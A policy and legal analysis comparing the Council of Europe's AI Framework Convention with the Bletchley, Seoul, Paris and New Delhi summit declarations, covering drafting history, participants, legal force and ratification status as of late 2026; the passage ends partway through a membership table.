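# The Council of Europe's AI Convention and the AI Safety Summit Declarations Compared

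## The treaty and the summits in outline

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), whose full title continues "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Governments, including some that took part in the Convention, also held AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and issued statements without legal force at each one (the summit texts). The Convention's drafters started from human rights law and what states owe to people when public bodies and companies use AI, while the hosts of the first two summits started from the most capable AI models and the damage these might do on a very large scale.

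### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, is separate from the European Union and from two EU institutions with almost the same name, the European Council and the Council of the European Union (Euronews, 2023). It dates from 1949, three years before the start of the European Coal and Steel Community, which later grew into the EU. It has 46 member states, from Iceland to Azerbaijan, with more than 700 million inhabitants. Its members include all 27 EU countries, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Russia was a member until March 2022, when the organisation expelled it over the invasion of Ukraine.

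The Council of Europe's best-known product is the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that every member state has joined. A person who believes that a member state has violated a right in the Convention can, after trying the national courts, take the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. If the Court finds a violation, the state has to put the matter right. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their permanent representatives, supervises what the state does. According to the Council of Europe, the Committee has overseen the implementation of 25,000 of the Court's judgments and decisions. The organisation's treaties are taken seriously in large part because of this record of applying general rights in rulings against particular governments.

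The Council of Europe has also produced more than 200 other treaties, some with members well beyond Europe. The United States, Australia and Japan take part in its convention on cybercrime, and its 1981 convention on data protection also has members outside the continent. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, describes the AI treaty as building on those two. Marc Rotenberg founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy network, and sat on the committees that prepared the treaty, so he writes as a participant and a supporter. The earlier conventions explain why the United States, Japan and Uruguay have signed a treaty written by a European human rights body.

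### The Convention

States that join the Convention agree to keep activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to decommissioning, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty sets out seven principles, including privacy, non-discrimination and transparency, as well as duties to assess risks and to give people a way to complain when an AI system has affected their rights. It applies directly to public authorities' use of AI, while each state chooses between two ways of meeting its obligations for private companies. It does not cover national defence. According to the Council of Europe's summary of the treaty, a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will monitor how far states keep their commitments. The Convention is not yet in force because only the EU has ratified it.

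### The summits

The British government convened the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed with the EU on a joint declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second day a smaller group of governments and AI companies agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release.

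South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers wrote of "severe risks", such as models that help someone make chemical or biological weapons or that evade human oversight. China, which had attended the Bletchley summit, is on neither list of signatories, but the UK government announced at the time that the sixteen companies making their own safety commitments at Seoul included a Chinese one.

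France organised the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 with India. It was called the AI Action Summit, without the word "safety" in its title. On the closing day, 58 countries signed a statement on open, inclusive and sustainable AI, but The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed.

India then held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which closed on 20 February 2026. According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the declaration came out a day later than expected, and 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it, this time including both the United States and China. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian reference page, gives a count of 91. The main theme was sharing AI's benefits fairly.

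Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the official theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, has said the meeting will focus on international law and on rules that all countries can accept. If it does, it will be closer to the subjects the treaty covers than any earlier summit. The United Arab Emirates will host the next summit in 2028.

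### Terms

A country that signs a treaty is a signatory. Signing shows that the government supports the text, but the country takes on the treaty's duties only by ratifying it, which in many countries requires parliament's approval. A country that has ratified is a Party, and the treaty binds it once the treaty is in force. International organisations can also sign and ratify where a treaty allows it, which is how the EU becomes a Party to the AI Convention.

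Years can pass between signing and ratifying, and some signatories never ratify. For example, 45 European countries and the EU have signed the Council of Europe's Istanbul Convention on violence against women, while 37 countries have ratified it. For the AI Convention to enter into force, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three.

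News reports often also speak of the "signatories" of a summit declaration. Governments put their names to these declarations, and New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, but governments do not ratify them and they create no legal duties.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general principles and leaves the detail to national law or later agreements. The preamble of the AI Convention recognises the treaty's "framework character" and allows for further instruments on specific issues. The Convention therefore contains no technical rules for particular kinds of model.

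"Frontier AI" is a term used at the summits. At Bletchley, governments applied it to general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and to narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. The definition in the companies' Seoul commitments, given in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leaves out the narrower systems. Both definitions compare a model with other models instead of setting a fixed level of ability or computing power, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is an ordinary one by the end of 2026.

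### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

Work on the treaty began in 2019, four years before the first summit, when the Council of Europe set up an ad hoc committee to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. A second committee took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, the date in the Council of Europe announcement reproduced in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Signing began in September 2024, when justice ministers met in Vilnius, and Rotenberg mistakenly gives that month as the date of adoption. The later signature dates come from *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

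| Date | The Convention | The summits |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A first committee begins to study whether a treaty is feasible | |
| 2022 | A second committee takes over and drafts the text | |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Negotiations are still going on | Bletchley Park: 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration |
| 17 May 2024 | The Committee of Ministers adopts the treaty | |
| 21–22 May 2024 | | Seoul: leaders' declaration, ministers' statement and company commitments |
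| 5 September 2024 | Opening in Vilnius; nine countries and the EU sign | |
| 23 October 2024 | | New Zealand joins the Bletchley Declaration |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro signs | |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Canada and Japan sign on 11 February | Paris: 58 countries sign the statement; the US and the UK do not |
| February–May 2025 | Liechtenstein, Switzerland and Ukraine sign | |
| 25 June 2025 | | Switzerland states its intention to host a summit in 2027 |
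| September 2025–January 2026 | Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Armenia sign | |
| February 2026 | | New Delhi: 88 countries and organisations endorse the declaration |
| May 2026 | North Macedonia signs; the EU ratifies on 15 May | |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania signs, the 21st signatory | |
| 14 August 2026 | | The Swiss government publishes its plans for the Geneva summit |
| 7 September 2026 | Anniversary conference in Zurich | The same conference counts as a preparatory event for Geneva |
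| December 2026 | Not in force | Six months to the Geneva summit |

The Bletchley summit took place during the last months of the treaty negotiation. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that Britain and other nations welcomed the Council of Europe's work on a treaty. The remark appears alongside several about other international efforts, in a passage on present-day harms such as election interference and discrimination.

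The Seoul summit opened four days after the Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), leaders named the Council of Europe as one of several bodies they wanted to work with, alongside the UN, the G7 and others. They also welcomed a recent UN General Assembly resolution and the revised AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, but they did not mention the treaty. The most likely reason is that diplomats had settled most of the wording before the treaty was adopted, though nothing in the declaration confirms this.

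Canada and Japan signed the Convention on 11 February 2025, the same day that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris summit statement. But the United States and the United Kingdom had both signed the Convention five months earlier, on the day it opened for signature, so a government's attitude to one process is a poor guide to its attitude to the other.

In 2026 the treaty and summit calendars began to overlap by design. According to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), the Zurich conference on the treaty's second anniversary was part of the "Road to Geneva", the Swiss programme of events before the 2027 summit, and its agenda included Switzerland's own path to ratification. Switzerland has signed the treaty but is not yet a Party to it, and it will host the next summit.

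A comparison of the two must establish which problems each instrument can address. A treaty about rights may or may not cover the risk of humans losing control of a model, and a declaration about frontier AI may do nothing for a person wrongly denied a benefit by ordinary software. The comparison must also establish whether the two instruments help each other, or whether governments gave one the attention and political will that the other needed.

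## Who wrote the texts

Two Council of Europe committees worked on the Convention from September 2019 to the spring of 2024. The British government began formal preparations for the Bletchley summit in early September 2023 and had an agreed declaration on 1 November. Membership and attendance lists allow a partial test of whether the texts differ because lawyers and diplomats wrote the treaty while technologists shaped the summit declarations. The lists support only part of that explanation.

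### The first committee and its study

The Committee of Ministers called for the feasibility work in May 2019 and in September set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to do it, with instructions to consult widely. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2021) lists 129 "representatives", all of them states or organisations: 47 member states (Russia still belonged), six observer states, 24 of the Council's own bodies, nine international organisations, 26 internet companies and trade bodies, and 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations. The list includes Apple, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Human Rights Watch and Access Now, and it has two entries for one telecoms association.

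CAHAI adopted its feasibility study on 17 December 2020, at an online meeting of more than 200 people, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). Homo Digitalis (2020), a Greek civil society group that works on digital rights, reported that its board secretary had spent four months helping to write the study as a member of CAHAI's policy group.

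The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) starts from worries about discrimination, surveillance, the weakening of human agency and interference in elections. Its chapter on principles reads like legal drafting, listing the rights at stake and what member states must do about them. But the committee also used technical reasoning, pointing out that a system with an error rate close to zero can still harm thousands of people if it makes decisions about millions, and that retraining a system on its own biased decisions can make the bias worse.

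CAHAI also had to consider what kind of treaty to recommend. An ordinary convention sets more concrete obligations than a framework convention and can give rights directly to people and companies. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis from Lund University, lists three advantages that the committee saw in the framework form:

- detailed legal obligations for AI systems could be premature;
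- states would be more willing to bind themselves;
- rigid regulation might obstruct innovation.

Framework conventions are the exception among Council of Europe treaties, as Stoyanova notes, so the choice needed some defending. The argument about states' willingness is a diplomatic judgement about what governments will accept and has little to do with AI. The results so far are mixed, with 21 signatories and one ratification. Homo Digitalis told the committee that it would accept a framework convention but preferred the stronger form.

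The study left the question open, and a later Council of Europe summary of CAHAI's work still referred to "a convention or framework convention", with non-binding instruments alongside it. According to the Explanatory Report, the official commentary on the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the ministers resolved it by instructing the next committee to write a framework convention that would be "conducive to innovation". The drafting instructions therefore included CAHAI's third argument.

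### The second committee and the closed drafting group

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 and held ten plenary sessions, the last in March 2024. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe joined as observers. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission represented the EU and brought staff from the EU's fundamental rights agency and data protection supervisor. Another 68 observers came from civil society and industry.

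These 68 were not part of the smaller group that did the drafting, whose sessions Stoyanova describes as confidential. In June 2023 the committee asked for a series of informal drafting group meetings, to run until December, on issues that states had not yet resolved, so much of the hardest bargaining probably took place there. Stoyanova found nothing in the public records of the plenaries about what individual states wanted. However, the committee published four drafts during the negotiations, and the civil liberties group Statewatch published a compilation of some governments' comments on the first one.

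The reason the group was closed is less certain. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* relays a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for the closure to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's unnamed sources said that the committee never formally took the decision, and that the secretariat, under American pressure and keen to get an American signature, wrote the proposal into the minutes as if the committee had agreed to it. The story is plausible, but it depends on those sources.

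In July 2023 civil society observers wrote to the committee's chair and secretariat to protest the exclusion. They blamed the negotiating states as a whole and did not single out Washington. Their letter appears in *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), one of the groups involved.

The Council of Europe states in the Explanatory Report that it was important to "closely involve" such groups in the negotiations. That fairly describes the plenaries. But an observer who sees a text only after governments have traded concessions over it has much less influence than the Greek campaigner who helped to write the feasibility study in 2020. Stoyanova's comparison of the drafts shows that the level of protection fell during the negotiations, notably with regard to private companies. It is hard to know whether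 observers in the drafting group could have prevented this, since states that wanted a weaker text would still have had to agree to a stronger one.

### How the summits were prepared

The Bletchley summit had no standing committee. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, opened formal preparations, and two representatives of the prime minister, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, began talks with governments and leading AI companies. Clifford ran the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, and Black was a former British negotiator at the G7 and G20. Donelan's ministry housed the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team of technical researchers that became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the summit.

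Outside experts had most influence through the preparatory papers. The ministry worked with research institutes, companies and civil society to write *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a survey of how developers could manage risk. It also encouraged AI companies to publish their own safety policies, and seven did a few days before the summit. Four preliminary events took place at or with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade body techUK. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre summit engagement*, participants broadly accepted the focus on frontier AI but also raised other risks to society.

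UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) quotes Clifford explaining that the guest list was short because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting. About 150 people attended.

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) gives the main passages. Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and the signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and Mozilla. The signatories objected that the summit was a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks from AI systems, and that the makers of those systems were helping to shape the rules. They wanted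 the agenda to include harms that people already faced, such as losing a job because of an algorithm's decision or getting an unfair credit assessment because of a postcode.

The UK government had already explained the narrow agenda in the introduction to its *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The meeting would concentrate on misuse of powerful models and on loss of control over them. The government said that bias, misinformation and job losses also mattered, but that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with them and the summit should not duplicate that work. It named the Council of Europe among the bodies already working on other risks from AI.

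This division of labour was reasonable in theory, but it must have looked worse in practice to some of the critics, because the treaty drafting group was closed to them too. Access Now, for example, signed the open letter and was an observer organisation at the treaty talks.

The critics were partly right about attendance. As of the day after the letter, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 industry bodies as confirmed attendees, so "dominated by Big Tech" is hard to support by numbers alone. Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were on the list. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), the institute's director tells ministers and company executives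 in person that a handful of firms might become even more dominant. But the list included no trade union, although unions had helped to organise the letter and had asked for a seat. The need for a small meeting explains why many groups were left out, but not why none of the 46 places went to a union.

Civil society had a smaller presence at Seoul. The participants list for the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) has nine academic and civil society bodies and 18 from industry. The Council of Europe, which had attended Bletchley, is not on it.

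### Lawyers, diplomats and technologists

The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) for the CAI's final plenary is the best evidence of who attended the treaty talks. It names participants and usually gives their job titles, but it covers the full committee, not the drafting group, so it is only indirect evidence of who worked on the wording.

Forty-three of the Council of Europe's 46 member states sent at least one delegate. Judging by job titles, 22 of those delegations included a lawyer or justice official, 21 included a diplomat, and at least 23 included someone from a digital, technology or innovation office. Many had a mixture. Denmark sent two people from its justice ministry, and Ukraine sent two from its ministry of digital transformation. Romania and Malta each sent a systems or technology architect. Four of the seven American delegates worked for the Department of Justice,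 two for the State Department and one for the White House science office.

So lawyers were prominent, but they were far from alone. AI developers, on the other hand, were nearly absent:

| Body or meeting | States | Companies and industry bodies | Civil society, academic and professional bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAHAI, membership in April 2021 | 53 | 26 | 17 |
| CAI, final plenary, March 2024 | 53 present | 4 present, of 24 listed | 20 present, of 31 listed |
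| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28, with the host | 40 | 46 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 20 | 18 | 9 |

The categories do not match exactly. For instance, the Council of Europe counts a few business groups as civil society and the engineers' association IEEE as a partner company. Even so, company attendance clearly differed. Google, Meta and Microsoft had places at the treaty talks but sent nobody to the last session, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list. All five attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Companies may have lobbied governments on the treaty without attending the talks.

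No comparable record exists for the summits. The British lists give organisations rather than people, so they do not identify the officials who negotiated the declarations. Attending a summit also did not necessarily mean helping to write its declaration. Countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, so officials must have settled most of the wording before the guests arrived. Eight of the countries whose ministers appear in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), including Chile and Kenya, are missing from the Seoul participants list.

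Technologists therefore mostly advised on the summit texts. They supplied concepts and background papers, and governments negotiated the statements. At Seoul, however, companies also made commitments of their own.

Some government departments worked on both the treaty and the summits. Britain's delegation to the final treaty session included officials from the technology ministry that had organised Bletchley, along with a Foreign Office adviser, a lawyer and human rights specialists. Switzerland sent staff from its Federal Office of Communications, which is now helping to prepare the Geneva summit. This overlap suggests that the difference between the texts owes more to the mandate than to the professions of the people involved. The treaty's negotiators had to stay within the Council of Europe's remit, while the British government could choose its own subject.

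### Traces in the wording

The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the text from the last plenary, is recognisably legal drafting. Its clauses set out who owes what to whom, and when the obligation does not apply. Nearly every article names who must act, usually with the formula "Each Party shall". Under one exception, "a Party shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security. The text also provides a remedy, "an effective possibility for persons concerned to lodge a complaint".

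The summit texts use a different vocabulary, much of it from the testing of AI models. In the Bletchley statement on safety testing, the UK government said that tests should address "the potentially harmful capabilities of AI models" and that governments had a growing role in ensuring that "external evaluations" took place. The third typical term, "threshold", appears in the UK government's summary of Seoul, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which describes companies setting "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". These terms are for deciding whether a model is too dangerous, and they can be useful even if nobody has a right to complain.

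The two vocabularies overlap, however. The Bletchley testing statement reads like the work of government negotiators. It says that states will cooperate "as appropriate", follow international standards "where possible" and act within their own legal frameworks. The treaty has just as many phrases of this kind. It also turns an engineering practice into a legal duty by asking states to require testing of AI systems before first use, "where appropriate". The Council of Europe lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political statements that inspired the negotiations, but does not specify which parts the drafters used. The drafters took the treaty's most technical sentence, the definition of an AI system, from a text that the OECD had revised on 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit ended.

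## Legal force and who is bound today

The Convention is not in force at the end of 2026, so its "Each Party shall" provisions bind nobody, and it creates no more legal duties than the summit texts do. Four more ratifications could bring it into force, whereas a summit declaration stays non-binding however many governments endorse it.

### From adoption to entry into force

A treaty passes through four stages before it binds anyone. Adoption, which the Convention reached in May 2024, fixes the wording but does not bind the governments that negotiated it.

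The Council of Europe's 46 member states, the EU and the eleven non-member states that helped to draft the treaty may sign it under its final clauses (Council of Europe, 2024).

To ratify, a government gets the approval its constitution requires and then deposits a document with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. An American president normally needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by objecting. News reports often blur the difference between signing and ratifying. Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025), for instance, covers a signature. Ukraine's parliament still has to ratify the convention.

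The last stage is entry into force, which happens once enough states have ratified the treaty. Until then, its main articles do not bind the states that ratified early, so no government has to meet the obligations alone.

### What a signatory already owes

Signing does have one legal effect before ratification. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies how treaties work, a state that has signed must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a Party. The United States did this in 2002, when it told the UN that it would not join the treaty founding the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law, meaning rules that bind states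 through general practice.

This interim duty requires very little under the AI Convention. The standard example of a breach is a state that agrees to hand over an object and then destroys it before the treaty takes effect, but the AI Convention involves no such object. A government whose actions were drastic enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, such as building an AI system for arbitrary mass surveillance, would usually be violating human rights treaties it had already ratified. The United Kingdom or Japan could leave its law unchanged for years without breaching Article 18, which does not oblige either state to set up a complaints procedure, assess risks or report to anyone.

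A similar duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, as long as its entry into force is not unduly delayed. The EU is in roughly this position, although the rule binds it through custom because the Vienna Convention covers only states.

### The EU's ratification

The EU took just over 20 months to go from signature to ratification. Two committees of the European Parliament backed the treaty in January 2026 by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026). The full Parliament gave its consent on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Parliament was consenting to the treaty's "conclusion", the EU's word for ratification. European Interest's *Parliament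 approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wrongly describes the vote as approving signature, which had taken place eighteen months earlier. National ministers approved ratification on 21 April, and the EU ratified on 15 May at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, the Moldovan capital, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

The ministers' decision also explains why no EU country has signed in its own name. Under EU law, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or change their scope. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), ministers found that the Convention largely overlaps with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, and with other EU law, and concluded that "only the Union should become a party".

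The EU will ask for 27 votes at the Conference of the Parties, because it would speak there as a single Party for all 27 member states. The Conference has to settle its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so any other Party could block the request. It might have good reason to, because the treaty can take effect with only five Parties, and an EU with 27 votes would then outvote the other four together. If the EU doesn't get the 27 votes, the Council of the European Union wants the Commission to propose that member states join alongside the EU.

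### What is still missing

The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since its fifth ratification. The 23 October 2026 copy of the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, with no date of entry into force for any signatory. The database's change log shows that new entries have appeared between four days and a month after the event, so the copy could be missing events from the preceding weeks. But no further ratification seems to have followed by early December.

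Four more signatories must therefore ratify, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The fourth could be any other signatory, such as Canada or Uruguay. If all four ratified before the end of December 2026, the Convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. For it to be in force when the Geneva summit opens on 21 June 2027, the last of the four would have to ratify by the end of February.

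The EU's decision to join the treaty without its member states has made entry into force harder, because 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members now cannot supply any of the three member-state ratifications required. The EU's fallback plan on voting does not help, because it addresses a problem that arises only once the treaty is in force. That leaves 19 countries, and 15 of them have signed (all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye).

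The first five countries to ratify the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which had the same rule for entry into force, were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. All but Albania are now in the EU, so under the current arrangement the other four could not have helped bring it into force. That convention opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004, about two years and seven months later. The AI Convention will have been open for that long in April 2027, so it is not yet slow by Council of Europe standards, though it is slow for a treaty about a fast-moving technology.

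Switzerland has the best-documented plans of any signatory. Burkhalter's survey of the Swiss legal position, *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026), reports that the justice ministry is to prepare a draft bill for public consultation by the end of 2026. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) confirmed in late October that the government was relying on the Convention for its AI policy and planned to take stock of where public authorities use AI. A Swiss consultation normally lasts at least three months, and parliament must then consider the bill, so Switzerland will almost certainly host the Geneva summit without having ratified the Convention.

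Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein might find ratification easier. They adopt most of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area, and if the AI Act applies there as intended, they could rely on much the same legislation as the EU. There is no sign yet that any of the three is about to ratify.

The treaty's entry into force does not depend on the size or AI industry of the countries that ratify it. If Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which together have fewer than 600,000 inhabitants, ratified it, the treaty would enter into force. It would then bind only those four and the EU.

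### What a summit declaration commits a state to

A document called a "declaration" can still be binding if the governments that agreed to it meant to take on legal duties. In 1994 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were an international agreement, because they set out commitments that the ministers had accepted.

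Nothing in the Bletchley Declaration suggests that the governments intended to be legally bound. It has no clauses on ratification, entry into force, disputes or withdrawal. It ends with a list of "countries represented" instead of signatures, and it never uses the word "shall". The governments "resolve" four times to do something, namely to work together, to intensify their cooperation on frontier AI, to support a network of scientific research and to keep up a global dialogue. They qualify their statements with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. Almost the only statement with a date is that they look forward to meeting again in 2024, and they did meet that year.

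The UK government announced the declaration as a "world-first agreement", but went on to describe it, fairly, as establishing a shared understanding of opportunities and risks. A country on the list has made a political promise. If it does nothing, other governments can complain or think less of it, but they cannot take it to court.

Governments often have good reasons for choosing this form. Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) lists four: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to be able to change the terms later, and to reach agreement quickly. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) adds that informal or weak commitments suit subjects where states are uncertain about the facts, because governments can learn from experience before they bind themselves. Such commitments also help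 states with very different interests to compromise.

The British government had its Bletchley Declaration within about two months, while the Convention has still not taken effect after seven years. China and the United States both accepted the declaration's wording. In it, governments admitted that nobody fully understands what the most advanced models can do and that the harm could be catastrophic. They would probably have negotiated much harder over that passage if it had obliged them to prevent the harm.

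Commitments in a non-binding declaration are less credible than those in a treaty. In Lipson's account, states choose a treaty when they want to stake their reputation on a promise, because a breach is then more conspicuous and does more damage to that reputation. Abbott and Snidal likewise argue that hard law makes commitments more believable, since it restricts what a government can later do and gives others a recognised way to object. A government can drop out of the summit process by not signing the next text, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. Leaving the Convention would require a formal notice to the Secretary General, and the state would remain bound for at least three more months. That barrier is fairly low, but it makes the decision public and gives others time to respond.

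Soft law can also be a step toward firmer commitments, although Abbott and Snidal note that states often prefer it for its own sake. A recent Swiss case suggests that governments may be in no hurry to take that step. A motion in the Swiss parliament, made with the Geneva summit in mind, calls for international rules on severe AI risks. According to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026), the government opposes the motion but shares part of the concern behind it.

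### Whether the treaty is soft as well

Abbott and Snidal do not divide agreements simply into binding and non-binding. They ask how binding an agreement is (obligation), how exactly it defines what states must do (precision), and how far it hands interpretation and enforcement to someone else (delegation). Hard law scores high on all three, and anything weaker on one or more of them is soft to that extent. By that measure the Convention is only partly hard:

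| | The Convention, once in force | The Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Legally binding on Parties | None |
| Precision | Low: general principles, with the detail left to each state | Low: broad aims, with national approaches expected to differ |
| Delegation | Limited: the Conference of the Parties can make recommendations, and each Party needs an independent oversight body, but no court has the task of enforcing the treaty | None |

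Doubt about how much the treaty adds comes largely from the phrase "adopt or maintain", which the Convention uses fourteen times to introduce what Parties must do. A government can therefore point to measures it already has. The general clause in Article 1 also refers to "legislative, administrative or other measures", and "other measures" is broad enough to include official guidance or voluntary codes for companies. If two Parties disagree about whether such measures are sufficient, they must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means, and neither can force the other to go to court.

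The EU's ratification supports this objection. Under the decision of the Council of the European Union, the EU will carry out the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. The European Parliament's committee report calls the treaty an international baseline and says that EU law already provides more protection. So the only party to ratify so far did not expect to have to change its rules.

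But "maintain" is also a duty. A Party that relies on an existing law to meet its obligations can no longer repeal that law without adequately replacing it. In the EU, an international agreement that the Union has concluded binds its institutions and ranks above ordinary legislation once it is in force. EU judges would then try to read the AI Act in line with the Convention, and a future EU legislature could not cut protection below the Convention's level without breaking EU law. That level is low and vaguely worded, so only a deep cut would fall below it.

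Parties must also report on what they have done and set up independent oversight, duties that the Bletchley Declaration does not contain. Courts may also use the treaty, although it does not make them responsible for enforcing it. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that it could interpret the European Convention on Human Rights in the light of other international instruments, including treaties that the state in the case had not ratified. On that reasoning, judges in Strasbourg could cite the AI Convention even before it enters into force. The Court has used non-binding texts in the same way, so the treaty's advantage comes only partly from its legal status. Its subject matter also helps, because a principle on privacy or discrimination is easier to use in a human rights case than a promise to cooperate on research into frontier models.

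Switzerland provides the best evidence that the Convention can lead to new rules. It has no equivalent of the AI Act, so it has fewer existing rules to "maintain". Burkhalter reports that the government intends to incorporate the Convention into Swiss law, mainly for public bodies, and to amend laws sector by sector where possible. Briefing papers for a Swiss Federal Administration workshop, the *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention*, cover nine subjects, including impact assessments, "red lines", automated decisions about individuals, and supervision. This range suggests that officials do not assume existing law and a few voluntary codes are enough, though it is unclear how much of it the final bill will cover.

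The objection is therefore strong for states that already regulate AI in detail, since ratifying requires them to change little. It is weaker for a country such as Switzerland. It may be strongest for a government that wants to do nothing and is willing to describe its present practice as compliance. Only reporting and criticism would constrain such a government, and nobody can tell how well those will work until the Conference of the Parties has met.

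### Membership compared

Only seven states and the EU are on the UK government's list of Bletchley countries and have also signed the Convention. The table counts New Zealand, which joined late, as a Bletchley country.

| Position | Number | States and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| On the Bletchley list and signed the Convention | 7 states and the EU | Canada, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom, United States; EU |
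| On the Bletchley list, reached by the Convention through the EU | 6 | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain |
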